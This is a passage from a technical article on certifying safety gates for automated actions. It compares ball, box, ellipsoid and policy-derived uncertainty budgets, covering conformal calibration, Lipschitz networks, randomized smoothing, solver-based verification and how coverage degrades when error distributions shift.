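The ellipsoid needed half as many measurements as the box in six of the seven cases, including the three not shown here, and a quarter as many in the seventh. In 1,900 simulated runs with the ellipsoid, the system always reached a decision and never chose the wrong option.

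These ratios are approximate because each relevant checkpoint is twice the size of the one before. A reported factor of two could mean a true factor between one and four, and a reported factor of four could mean a true factor between two and eight.

The two sets don't have exactly the same coverage either. Ahadi and Paynabar sized the ellipsoid by simulating the distribution of the estimates, but sized the box with general inequalities that leave some slack. In the cases with two measurement types and large samples, the box extends about 4.0 standard errors in each direction, when about 3.5 would match the ellipsoid's coverage. The required number of measurements grows with the square of the width, so the box needs about a third more measurements than it would at equal coverage.

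The rest of the ellipsoid's advantage agrees with the effective-number rule. With four estimated values at the coverage used here, the threshold is about 1.4. In the four cases with two options and two measurement types, the certificate depends on both means and both variances. The noisier measurement contributes most of the uncertainty, and the effective number is roughly 3. The rule therefore predicts that the ellipsoid will do better and that a box with matched coverage will need about twice as many measurements.

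## Certifying a learned gate

The exact test works because an affine policy's weights and limits are known. Some safety rules, however, exist only as past decisions, such as a bank's labels for which payments turned out to be fraudulent. An engineer can train a neural network h to reproduce those decisions, with a positive output h(x) meaning "allow". The gate must verify that h stays positive for every error in the budget, but no short formula gives the lowest value of h over a ball, a box or an ellipsoid.

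Engineers have three main ways around this. They can limit how fast the gate's output changes (a Lipschitz bound), average the gate over random noise (randomized smoothing), or use software that analyses the network's layers (verification). Each method suits some budget shapes better than others.

### A certificate for the gate, not for the policy

All of these methods certify the network's verdict. If the certificate is valid and the real error lies inside the budget, the network would also allow the action at the true record, but it may be wrong to do so. A false allow therefore requires either an escape, where the real error falls outside the budget, or a mistake by the network. The rate of false allows among all decisions is at most the sum of those two rates. If 5% of decisions are escapes and the network wrongly allows 2% of the true records, the bound is 7%.

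Delattre and colleagues trained a Lipschitz gate to imitate a known policy on real payment data. Of the actions it certified, 8.2% were unsafe for some record in the budget, compared with none for the exact gate. The certificates were correct about the network, but the network had learned the policy imperfectly.

In another test, the policy was the fraud label, which the network predicted only moderately well. When an adversary could choose any error within the budget, the Lipschitz gate certified 72% of the safe payments but let through 41% of the fraud. The smoothed gate certified 40% of the safe payments and let through 4.4% of the fraud.

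Changing the budget's shape can't correct a network that has learned the wrong rule, but removing irrelevant fields sometimes can. For a policy that depended on five fields, a network trained on 100 fields matched the policy on 74% of records, and one trained on only those five matched it on 98%.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L·d. An error of length at most ε can then lower the output by at most L·ε, so the gate can allow the action if

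h(x) > L·ε.

This test covers a ball. CAGE's version builds the network from orthogonal layers, which preserve lengths and so keep L at 1.

For a single affine condition, h(x) = b − wᵀx has the same slope everywhere, so L equals ‖w‖₂ and the test is exact for a ball. A network's slope varies, and L must be at least as large as the steepest slope. Where the network is flatter, the test requires a larger h(x) than necessary.

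Rescaling gives an ellipsoid, as it does with the exact test. If the engineer divides each field by its scale aᵢ before training, a network with L = 1 in the new units satisfies the budget √(Σ (eᵢ/aᵢ)²) ≤ r whenever its output is above r.

The rescaling has to come before training. In the six-field example, if the network already has L = 1 in the original units, its bound is the same in every direction, so it can certify the ellipsoid only by covering it with a ball whose radius is the longest semi-axis. That requires an output above 0.100, compared with 0.080 for the calibrated ball, so changing to the ellipsoid after training would make this gate allow fewer actions.

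A box is harder still to certify because, in scaled units, the corners of a box of half-width r are r√k from the centre, and a ball must have that radius to cover it. In the example, the output would have to exceed 2.63 × √6, or about 6.4, while the ellipsoid with the same coverage requires 3.55.

The calibrated ellipsoid is always at least as good as the box here. A ball that covers the box in scaled units is an ellipsoid in the original units. It has at least 95% coverage, so the ellipsoid calibrated to exactly 95% fits inside it. The calibrated ellipsoid is at least as good even for a limit on one field, where the box does better under the exact test. To recover the box's advantage, the engineer would need a network with a bound on the sum of its scaled slopes, Σ aᵢ|∂h/∂xᵢ|, which is the dual norm for a box.

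### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing works with any gate, even one the engineer can query but not inspect. The engineer runs the gate on thousands of copies of the record, each with random noise added to its numerical fields, and measures the share p of runs in which the gate allows the action. The smoothed gate allows the action only if p is high enough. A small error in the record shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so p can change only slightly.

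Suppose every field gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Among all gates with share p, the one that an error hurts most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the error. For that gate, an error of length ε lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the share must stay at or above a threshold τ, the certificate covers every error of length up to

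σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Only the error's length matters, so the certified region is a ball. Delattre and colleagues use σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.90. With these values, a budget of radius 0.10 requires a share of 98.9%.

Giving each field its own noise level produces an ellipsoid, by a change of variables:

1. Field i gets noise with standard deviation σaᵢ, so its noisy value is xᵢ + σaᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is a standard Gaussian.
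2. Write uᵢ = xᵢ/aᵢ. The noisy value becomes aᵢ(uᵢ + σzᵢ).
3. Define a new gate that takes u, multiplies each field by its scale, and runs the original gate. Smoothing the original gate with uneven noise is the same as smoothing the new gate with equal noise.
4. The ball certificate holds for any gate, including the new one. It covers every error with √(Σ (eᵢ/aᵢ)²) ≤ R, where R is the radius from the formula above.

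Hong, Kundu and colleagues prove a general version in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025). It covers many noise distributions and allows any invertible matrix in place of the scales, so the ellipsoid can also be tilted. Unlike with a Lipschitz network, the engineer can change the scales after training and still have a valid certificate. But the gate may answer less consistently if its training data never contained that kind of noise.

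Boxes become hard to certify as the number of fields grows. With Gaussian noise, a certified box has to fit inside the certified ball, so with k fields its half-width is only 1/√k of the radius. Noise spread evenly over a box of half-width λ does worse in high dimensions, although it seems a better match. If an error shifts every field by δ, the noise boxes before and after the shift share only (1 − δ/2λ)ᵏ of their volume. Even if the gate allows the action in every run, the certificate requires an overlap of more than half. The certified half-width is therefore at most 0.22λ for six fields and about 0.000009λ for an image of 150,528 numbers.

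Noise can also produce impossible records, such as a negative latency, and discarding them can invalidate the certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example in which a filter keeps only the noisy inputs that a model classifies with high confidence. Applying the usual formula to the vote share among the remaining inputs certifies a radius of 0.191, but the verdict changes at a distance of 0.1. The paper proves that the formula stays valid if the retained set is fixed and convex, as it is when the only constraint is a valid range for each field. For other filters, counting discarded inputs as votes for neither verdict restores a valid certificate. Clipping impossible values to the nearest valid ones is also safe, because it becomes part of the gate.

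### ANCER and later ellipsoid certificates

Ellipsoid certificates come mostly from image recognition, where researchers try to certify the largest possible region around each image rather than declare a budget in advance. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a certified ball can extend only as far as the nearest decision boundary, even if the boundary is far away in most other directions. They certified ellipsoids instead, using a separate noise level for each pixel.

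Certified regions can be compared by containment or by volume. Under the superset criterion, one certificate is superior to another if its region strictly contains the other's. An ellipsoid contains a ball with the same centre when its shortest semi-axis is at least the ball's radius. The volume comparison uses a proxy radius, the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region. For an ellipsoid of radius r with scales a₁ to a_k, the proxy radius is r(a₁a₂…a_k)^(1/k).

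The superset criterion is the useful one for a gate because a gate can allow an action only if the certified region contains the whole budget. The proxy radius can be misleading, since an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.40 and 0.05 has a proxy radius of 0.14 but doesn't contain a declared ball of radius 0.10.

For each image, ANCER starts from the single noise level that gives the largest ball. It then adjusts each pixel's noise level over 100 optimisation steps to increase the proxy radius while keeping that ball inside the ellipsoid.

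On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one standard network classified 51% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5 when every image got the same noise. Choosing the best ball for each image raised this to 62%, and ANCER raised it to 77%, counting only the largest ball inside each ellipsoid. Across the tests of ellipsoids, that inner ball's average radius was 13% to 47% larger than with the best ball per image, and the average proxy radius was 38% to 63% larger. But with one training method, ANCER's accuracy at several larger radii was below that of fixed noise.

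If the system chooses the noise separately for each input, a certificate at x doesn't guarantee that the system gives the same verdict at a nearby record x′. The certificate applies to a gate smoothed with x's noise, but the system would choose different noise for x′. Eiras and colleagues handle this by keeping earlier certified regions in memory and checking new ones for overlaps. The answer can then depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and checking takes more computation as the memory grows. In their reported results, the system abstains whenever two regions overlap.

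Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that several earlier methods of this type lacked a formal guarantee. They studied a single noise level per input and found that in high dimensions, nearby inputs must have almost equal levels. For a CIFAR-10 image with a share of 99.9%, no certificate is possible against a neighbour whose noise level is less than 95.3% of the image's own. The restriction is much weaker for small records. With six fields, the same inequality gives a threshold of only about 20%. Their own method varies the noise slowly enough to be provably valid, but according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), it brought no notable gain in accuracy over constant noise.

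Later work made ellipsoid certificates more general. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) shows that with uneven Gaussian noise, the certified ball depends only on the smallest noise level. It also shows that shifting the average of the noise leaves the guarantee unchanged, so designers can choose the shift that makes the gate's verdicts most consistent. Hong, Kundu and colleagues extended both ideas to other kinds of noise and used neural networks to choose the noise levels. They report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. This gain is relative, and baseline accuracy at large radii can be low. In the ANCER tests, fixed noise certified only 2% to 9% of CIFAR-10 images at the largest radius.

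An engineer certifying a gate has less reason to choose a different region for each record. Eiras and colleagues chose the noise per image because a fixed uneven pattern can do much worse than equal noise when the boundary lies in a different direction for each image. In a gate, the budget's shape comes from the tool's errors, so the engineer can use the calibrated scales for every record. Using the same scales throughout avoids the objection and leaves only one smoothed gate to compare with the policy.

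### Bound propagation and mixed-integer verification

Bound propagation starts with a range for each field and computes the range of each network unit, layer by layer, through to the output. A list of ranges is a box, so the method handles boxes directly. It can also start from a ball or an ellipsoid, because the units in the first layer compute weighted sums and the worst-case shift formulas give the exact ranges of those sums. In its simplest form, the method then keeps only the ranges and discards information about which values can occur together, so the final range is often too wide.

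Mixed-integer verification avoids this loss for networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. For each unit, a yes-or-no variable records which case applies, and the rest of the network is linear. A solver can then find the lowest output over the budget. A box adds two linear inequalities per field.

A ball requires a quadratic condition. Delattre and colleagues kept their problem linear by enclosing the ball in a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The result is exact for the polytope and safe for the ball, but the gate may refuse some actions because of errors outside the ball. After rescaling, the same polytope would work for an ellipsoid.

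In the three test settings, the solver still certified every robustly safe decision, taking about 1.7 seconds per record. In one setting, 0.85% of the actions it certified were unsafe under the policy. The Lipschitz test on the same network had no false allows there because it refused the actions that the network got wrong, along with many safe ones.

### What each method loses

Delattre and colleagues used a ball-shaped uncertainty budget to compare the faster methods on decisions labelled by a policy engine. The table shows the share of robustly safe decisions that each method allowed, with ranges across finance, system monitoring and operations.

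| Method | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.03 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test of the policy | 100% | 100% | under 0.001 ms |
| Lipschitz gate | 27–37% | 41–54% | about 8 ms |
| Smoothing, 10,000 samples | 23–32% | 43–52% | about 46 ms |
| Smoothing, 2,000 samples | 13–19% | 40–47% | about 10 ms |

Smoothing leaves some decisions uncertified even with a perfect gate and unlimited samples. Delattre and colleagues show that, for a flat boundary, a record must be at least ε + σΦ⁻¹(τ) away from the boundary to be certified. At their settings this distance is 0.228, more than twice the budget's radius. Less noise would reduce the excess distance, but the gate would need a higher share to certify the same radius.

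Sampling adds a further loss because the gate must use a cautious estimate of the share. With 2,000 samples for each of eight categorical states, even a unanimous vote gives an estimate of only about 99.55%. When τ is raised to 0.95, an action needs 99.59% to pass, so none can. This matches the zero recovery measured at that setting.

Smoothing certificates can also fail by chance, and the risk accumulates over many decisions. In a separate finance test, smoothing recovered 12% of the robustly safe decisions when each certificate had a 0.1% chance of failing. It recovered only 0.5% when the total chance of failure over a million decisions had to stay below 1%. A Lipschitz certificate doesn't have this risk because it involves no sampling.

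The Lipschitz gate instead lost decisions because its outputs were often too small to pass the test. Its measured slope reached about 0.98, so the bound of 1 was nearly tight. The solver also certified all the robustly safe decisions for this type of network, so the network's verdicts on them were right throughout the budget.

Scaling the inputs can fix much of this. Delattre and colleagues multiplied all numerical fields by a common factor before training, which let the network respond more steeply to them and raised the required output by the same factor. Recovery in finance reached 59% with a factor of 3 and 78% with 6, and on server measurements it reached 100%. So 27–37% isn't a ceiling for Lipschitz gates. But in finance, when the budget allowed two categorical faults, factors of 4 or more led the gate to certify some actions that the policy forbade.

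### How far a change of shape can help

Delattre and colleagues compared the three shapes only with the exact test, which allowed 45% of decisions with the ball and 62% with the ellipsoid. If a learned gate recovered a third of those decisions under either shape, it would allow 15% with the ball and 21% with the ellipsoid. The relative gain would be the same, but switching from the ball to the ellipsoid would save only 6 reviews per 100 decisions instead of 17. Keeping the ball and replacing the learned gate with an exact test would save 30.

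Shrinking the budget also has limited value. With the radius cut from 0.10 to 0.03, the Lipschitz gate still refused about half of the robustly safe decisions. In the six-field example, moving from the ball to the ellipsoid doesn't shrink the budget that much in any direction, and it enlarges the budget along the noisy fields.

Per-field scaling could help a Lipschitz gate more than this calculation suggests. Dividing by the scales enlarges the quiet fields most, so the network can respond more steeply to them, much as it did with the common factor. But the experiments with common factors don't show how large that effect would be.

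Writing the policy as weighted-sum conditions, where possible, helps more than any change of shape and also removes the network's mistakes. Otherwise, it seems best to fix the input scaling first. A deployment could then run the Lipschitz test on every action and use the solver only for actions that the test refuses. The solver takes 1.7 seconds, which is slow for a gate but less than the 2.5 seconds the language model took to write its output in the same experiments. With a small network, this two-step check would recover most of what the Lipschitz test loses, and the choice of shape would again matter about as much as it does under the exact test.

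## Correlated errors and sets shaped by the decision

The ball, the weighted box and the diagonal ellipsoid all leave out correlation between errors. For example, when a record comes from an outdated cache, every amount in it may be too low at once. A full ellipsoid accounts for this by including the covariance of each pair of fields. An engineer who knows the policy can also build the budget from the policy's conditions, so that errors that can't break a condition don't enlarge the budget.

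### The full ellipsoid

The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each field's error on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of fields in the other entries. The full ellipsoid contains the errors with √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e) ≤ r, and its worst-case shift is

r√(wᵀΣw).

This follows from the general-norm theorem of Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim. Setting M = Σ^(−1/2) turns (Mᵀ)⁻¹w into Σ^(1/2)w, whose squared length is wᵀΣw, the variance of wᵀe. The full ellipsoid therefore requires a margin of r standard deviations of the weighted sum for every condition. Calibration works as before, with √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e) as the score and Σ estimated from the first part of the data.

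Suppose a record takes two amounts from the same cached page. Their errors are Gaussian, each with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, and have a correlation of 0.8. The sum of the errors has a standard deviation of 0.095, compared with 0.071 if they were independent. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.032, because most of the error cancels.

At 95% coverage, the full ellipsoid has a multiplier of 2.45. The diagonal ellipsoid is a disc here, since the two scales are equal, and it needs 2.67 because correlated errors are more often large in both fields at once. The table gives the worst-case shifts, with certified autonomy in brackets for margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The last column shows a compromise, explained below, that uses a correlation of 0.4.

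| The condition limits | Diagonal ellipsoid | Full ellipsoid | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the fields | 0.189 (53%) | 0.232 (42%) | 0.193 (52%) |
| The difference | 0.189 (53%) | 0.077 (81%) | 0.127 (68%) |
| One field | 0.134 (67%) | 0.122 (69%) | 0.116 (71%) |

The full ellipsoid does much better on the difference and worse on the sum. With a correlation of −0.8, these two rows would swap. So an accurate description of the errors doesn't guarantee higher autonomy, and which shape is better again depends on the policy.

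Write r_D and r_F for the multipliers of the diagonal and the full ellipsoid. The full ellipsoid has the smaller shift when

wᵀΣw / Σ aᵢ²wᵢ² < (r_D / r_F)².

The left side is the variance of the weighted sum divided by what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated. This ratio is 1.8 for the sum, 0.2 for the difference and 1 for a single field, and the right side is 1.19. For Gaussian errors in up to seven fields at 95% coverage, the right side is never below 1, by the inequality used to compare the ball with the ellipsoid. For a limit on one field, the diagonal ellipsoid is therefore never better than a full ellipsoid with the correct Σ.

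Correlation only measures whether errors tend to have the same sign or opposite signs. If a fault makes both fields badly wrong but in unrelated directions, the correlation is zero and the full ellipsoid is the same as the diagonal one.

### Estimating the covariances

A diagonal ellipsoid in k fields needs k scales, while Σ has k(k+1)/2 separate entries. For six fields that is 21 numbers instead of 6, and for twenty fields it is 210 instead of 20.

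Small samples cause trouble because the score uses the inverse of Σ. By chance, some weighted sum of the fields varies unusually little in the sample, which makes the ellipsoid too thin in that direction. New errors then get high scores in that direction, so calibration has to enlarge the whole ellipsoid. With fewer errors than fields, some weighted sum is exactly zero in every past error, and the estimated matrix has no inverse.

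For Gaussian errors, the score follows Hotelling's T² distribution, which shows roughly how much estimating Σ increases the multiplier. With six fields, the multiplier at 95% coverage is 3.55 if Σ is known exactly. It rises to about 4.7 if the engineer estimates Σ from 20 errors, 3.9 with 50 and 3.6 with 200. If the errors are independent, a diagonal ellipsoid needs a multiplier of only about 3.8 with 20. With twenty fields, the full ellipsoid's multiplier is about 40% larger than with known Σ when the engineer has 50 errors, and about 7% larger with 200. Coverage stays at 95% in all cases because the engineer sets the radius on separate data.

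Shrinkage reduces the instability. If S is the estimated covariance matrix and D is its diagonal part, the engineer uses

(1 − λ)S + λD

with λ between 0 (the full ellipsoid) and 1 (the diagonal one). This leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every correlation by 1 − λ. The "Halfway" column in the table uses λ = 0.5.

That column assumes the true Σ is known, so estimation error plays no part in its good results. The halfway set needs slightly more margin than the disc for the sum, clearly less than the disc for the difference, and the least of the three sets for a single field. It seems sensible to run the policy with several values of λ on the first part of the data and keep the value that allows the most safe actions.

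### A budget built from the policy's conditions

Any ellipsoid still covers errors that couldn't make an action unsafe, and covering them was the main cause of the overprotection calculated earlier. If the policy's conditions are wⱼᵀx ≤ bⱼ for j = 1, …, m, the engineer can directly calibrate the largest harmful increase in any wⱼᵀx.

1. From the first part of the errors, estimate σⱼ, the standard deviation of wⱼᵀe, for each condition.
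2. For each error in the second part, compute the score maxⱼ wⱼᵀe/σⱼ, which is the largest standardised increase in any condition.
3. Sort the scores and take the usual rank as the multiplier q.
4. Allow an action only if bⱼ − wⱼᵀx ≥ qσⱼ for every condition.

The budget is the set of all errors e with wⱼᵀe ≤ qσⱼ for every j. This set is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, one for each condition. It can extend without limit in directions that the policy ignores or in which errors only make the action safer.

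The conformal guarantee applies as before, because the score is a fixed formula once the engineer has estimated the σⱼ. With probability at least 95%, the new error raises each condition j by at most qσⱼ, so every condition that passed its test holds for the true record. The method needs no matrix inverse and only m standard deviations, however many fields the record has.

Suppose the policy in the two-field example limits both the sum and the difference. Their errors are independent, so 95% joint coverage requires √0.95, or 97.5%, for each. Only upward errors count, so q = 1.95. The shift is 0.185 for the sum, with 54% autonomy, and 0.062 for the difference, with 85% autonomy. Each shift is smaller than all three in the table for the same condition.

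By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of wᵀe/√(wᵀΣw) over all weights w is √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), the full ellipsoid's score. If the σⱼ come from the same Σ, the largest value over a short list of conditions can't be greater. So q is at most r on the same calibration errors, and the margin for each condition on the list is no larger than under the full ellipsoid.

The same argument applies to the ball, box and ellipsoid. Let hⱼ be the shape's worst-case shift for condition j when its radius or multiplier is 1. An error with score s under that shape raises condition j by at most s·hⱼ. The score maxⱼ wⱼᵀe/hⱼ is therefore never higher than the original score, so if the engineer recalibrates with it, no condition needs a larger margin than before. Once the policy is fixed, the original shape affects only the ratios between the conditions' margins.

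The gain is largest for short policies. For Gaussian errors, one condition needs 1.645 standard deviations and 12 independent conditions need 2.63, compared with 3.55 under the six-field ellipsoid.

### A test in advertising

*Decision-Calibrated Conformal Uncertainty for Pacing Decisions in Streaming Advertising* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing how fast advertising campaigns spend their money. A platform picks one of 12 pacing rules based on a forecast of the available advertising space. A forecast error's score is its largest effect, in either direction, on any rule's combined value and constraints.

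They prove that this score is the smallest bound of its kind that is valid for every rule and every error. The comparison covers all nonnegative bounds that double when the error doubles and that, for the sum of two errors, are at most the sum of their separate bounds.

The calibrated ball's radius exceeds the decision-based radius by more as the number of irrelevant fields grows. If one field matters, m others don't, and every error is either +1 or −1, the ball has a radius of √(1 + m), while the decision-based radius stays at 1. In the simulation with 256 irrelevant fields, the ball's radius was 16.03.

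Another of their simulations used 8 relevant directions in a space of 16 dimensions. On average, a ball drawn around the set of relevant directions gave bounds 2.36 times larger than necessary, and a box gave bounds 3.72 times larger than necessary. These ratios compare enclosing sets rather than sets with equal coverage. At 95% coverage, with independent Gaussian errors of equal size, a ball would need 5.13 standard deviations for each relevant direction and the decision-based set would need 2.73, so the ball's bound would be about 1.9 times larger.

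The main experiments combined response and traffic patterns from two public datasets, Criteo Uplift and KuaiRand, with invented budgets, targets and pacing rules. On the Criteo data, which had only 30 test periods, choosing by the forecast alone broke at least one constraint in five periods (16.7%). The decision-based method certified a more cautious rule that did so in one period (3.3%), with 4% less value. On the KuaiRand data, the method certified nothing.

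Shekhar and Howard also report a radius of 18.4 on the Criteo data, compared with 7,236.7 for a generic method. The ratio of almost 400 is hard to interpret because the generic radius measures forecast errors, while the smaller one measures their effect on decisions. The generic method also appears to use its radius directly as the required margin, whereas the test for a ball would multiply the radius by the length of the weight vector.

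The guarantee also falls short of the intended 90%. The method calibrates four separate radii at 97.5% each, and the conformal rule needs at least 39 past errors for that level, but the experiment had only 30. The largest of 30 scores gives average coverage of 96.8%, so the four radii together guarantee about 87%.

### Learned and selected directions

If a system chooses its own plan, the weights depend on the plan, so the engineer may not know in advance which directions matter. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* learns these directions from data. Its score is the largest of K weighted sums of the errors, each with its own constant added. The learning step adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the worst-case loss of the resulting plans. A second step sets the radius on independent data, for the same reason that the scales of a box need their own data.

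The exact version of the learning step needs a yes-or-no variable for each past error, which limits it to small problems, though a smoother approximation can handle more data. A gate with an affine policy doesn't need the learning step, because the policy already contains the directions.

*Which Directions Matter?* (Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues, 2026) selects a few directions from a long list of candidates. It adds one direction at a time, always the one that most improves the average worst-case shift over a set of test directions. This rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible average, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

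In practice it did far better. On image-classification tasks, it reached a 99% target for this measure with 10 of 2,000 directions, and with 30 of 15,000. Random selection didn't reach the target even with 50 directions. The method also found fully robust plans for 55 of 64 integer planning problems, and a variant that targets the largest shortfall found them for 58. But adding directions didn't always help. The variant succeeded on 59% of the problems with 5 directions and 39% with 30.

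Their calibration rule isn't enough for a certified gate, because an error can pass it and still lie outside the budget. The rule limits the largest inner product of the error with any chosen direction, but the budget contains only mixtures of those directions with a limited total weight. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the radius is 1. The error (1, 1) passes the calibration check, since each inner product is 1. But the budget is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which excludes this error. For a condition on the sum of the fields, the budget gives a worst-case shift of 1, while this error raises the sum by 2. An engineer could fix this by scoring each error by the smallest total weight that reproduces it.

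### Calibrating safety instead of coverage

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents DISC, a method that calibrates the safety of the allowed actions directly. For each past case with a known outcome, DISC finds the smallest multiplier at which every action the test would allow is truly safe. It then takes the multiplier at the usual rank. For a new case, the probability that all the allowed actions are safe is at least the chosen level.

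An error outside the budget no longer counts as a failure if every allowed action stays safe. Bao and colleagues prove that, on the same data, DISC's multiplier is never larger than the one from ordinary coverage, so DISC allows every action the ordinary test allows and possibly more.

For an affine policy, DISC can give the polyhedron described above. Suppose the starting shape is the full ellipsoid and actions can lie at any distance from the limits. An error e makes an action unsafe under condition j if the action's margin is less than wⱼᵀe. The hardest such action to exclude has a margin just below this value, and excluding it requires a multiplier of wⱼᵀe/σⱼ. The largest of these multipliers over all conditions is the same score as before, except that DISC replaces negative values with zero. If only a few actions are available, a smaller multiplier may be enough.

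In a simulated driving task that required a minimum distance from an obstacle at every moment, the coverage-based test never left any manoeuvre allowed, while DISC often did. In a resource-allocation task, optimising the shape of an ellipsoid lowered costs under both methods of calibration. DISC was still less conservative than the coverage-based method when both used optimised shapes, so the shape and the calibration target seem to be separate sources of conservatism.

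The optimised version uses the same data to choose the shape and the multiplier, which weakens the exact guarantee. Splitting the data restores it.

*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) studies upper bounds on loss that hold with a stated probability. It proves that it is enough to consider bounds obtained from the worst case over a confidence set, which is a set that contains the truth with a stated probability. Using confidence sets therefore loses nothing, although DISC may look like a way to get guarantees without them.

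The idea behind the result is to turn any valid bound on an action's loss into a set of states of the world, those in which the bound is true. This set is a confidence set because it contains the true state with at least the stated probability, and the worst loss over it is no greater than the bound.

This also explains the ellipsoid with a multiplier of 1.645, which contained only about 16% of the errors but limited the risk of breaking any single condition to 5%. For one condition, the corresponding confidence set is the half-space of errors that raise wᵀx by at most 1.645 standard deviations, and it contains 95% of the errors. So a bound on loss can always come from a confidence set, but the set may have to depend on the decision. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a ball, a box or an ellipsoid.

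### Calibrating regret

Even a large error in the costs may not matter to a system that chooses its own plan, because the same plan may still be best. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) therefore calibrates regret, the extra cost of a plan compared with the best one in hindsight.

The researchers use an upper bound on regret called SPO+ as the score, which keeps the comparison between plans finite. Scoring by the regret of the plan that the forecast recommends gives a valid bound for that plan, but they prove that every other plan then has unlimited worst-case regret, so the resulting set cannot be used to compare plans.

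Tests of the method used knapsack problems with 20 items of uncertain value, where a plan can include a fraction of an item. The target coverage was 90%.

| Plan based on | Average regret | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast alone | 7.6 | 38.7 | 60.6 |
| Regret set | 11.1 | 35.1 | 52.6 |
| Ball | 20.0 | 57.1 | 77.0 |
| Box | 8.8 | 40.7 | 64.4 |
| Ellipsoid fitted to similar past cases | 624.1 | 1,374.6 | 1,682.1 |

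The regret set reduced the worst outcomes, but its average regret was 46% higher than with the forecast alone. The other three sets did worse than the forecast on every measure. Part of the difference arises because the regret set minimised worst-case regret, while the others minimised worst-case cost. Zhao and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage when they matched the objectives. The ellipsoid's very poor result could be due to an unstable covariance matrix, which has 210 distinct entries for 20 items.

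This method is of little use for a gate, because a gate only has to check whether a proposed action is safe, not whether it is the best one available.

### A reusable set or one tied to the policy

A ball, box or ellipsoid remains valid when the policy changes, as long as the errors keep the same distribution. A polyhedron built from one policy covers only the conditions used to build it and any others they imply.

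In the two-field example, the policy limits the sum and the difference (the first field minus the second). Suppose someone adds a limit on the first field. The error in that field is half the error in the sum plus half the error in the difference, so the existing budget limits it to (0.185 + 0.062)/2, or about 0.124. If someone instead adds a limit on the second field, the error in that field is half the error in the sum minus half the error in the difference. The budget has no lower limit on the error in the difference, so the worst-case shift is infinite, and a sound gate would have to refuse every action until the engineer recalibrates.

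In general, the old polyhedron gives a finite shift for a new condition only if the new condition's weights are a sum of nonnegative multiples of the old conditions' weights. When Shekhar and Howard removed a direction that mattered from their set, the bound failed for 15.1% of the test errors. That test deliberately included errors in the relevant directions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often a real gate would fail.

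Changing the limits bⱼ doesn't require recalibration, because they don't appear in the score and q stays the same. Removing a condition is also safe without recalibration, although q may then be larger than necessary. Changing a weight or adding a condition generally requires new scores.

An engineer who has stored the full error vectors can recalibrate without new audits by computing the new scores from them. Storing only the old scores isn't enough. The new conditions must also not depend on the calibration errors. If someone chooses the weights because they give a small q on those errors, the guarantee fails and the engineer needs fresh data.

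A reusable set makes the most sense when several policies use the same tool, or when the people who edit the policy can't trigger a recalibration. A set tied to the policy suits a stable rule with few conditions and many irrelevant fields.

An engineer can also keep both sets. For example, the gate could use a polyhedron with 96% coverage for the current conditions and a full ellipsoid with 99% coverage for any condition added since the last calibration. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most 5%. In the two-field example, raising the polyhedron's coverage from 95% to 96% increases its margins by about 5%. The ellipsoid needs at least 99 calibration errors to reach 99% coverage.

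## How a calibrated budget fails in use

A certificate covers only the errors inside the budget, and nothing in the gate's output shows when the real error lies outside. The limit on false allows therefore equals the escape rate, which is the share of decisions whose real error lies outside the budget. The 5% escape rate comes from calibration, so it holds only while new errors resemble those seen in calibration. If escapes rise to 40% of decisions, the limit rises to 40% as well.

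No calibration method can guarantee coverage if the data distribution can change arbitrarily. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. According to the paper, this distance is impractical to estimate from samples alone. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a generally tighter bound based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

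*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) adds that the relevant distance is between the calibration scores (residuals, in its setting), not between the raw data. The ball, the box and the ellipsoid assign different scores to the same error, so the same change in the errors can reduce their coverage by very different amounts.

### When the errors in one field grow

The six-field example has three noisy fields, three quiet ones and independent Gaussian errors. Suppose a tool update triples the typical error in one field and the engineer doesn't change the budget.

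| Change | Ball | Weighted box | Diagonal ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One quiet field's errors triple | 90% | 59% | 62% |
| One noisy field's errors triple | 56% | 59% | 62% |

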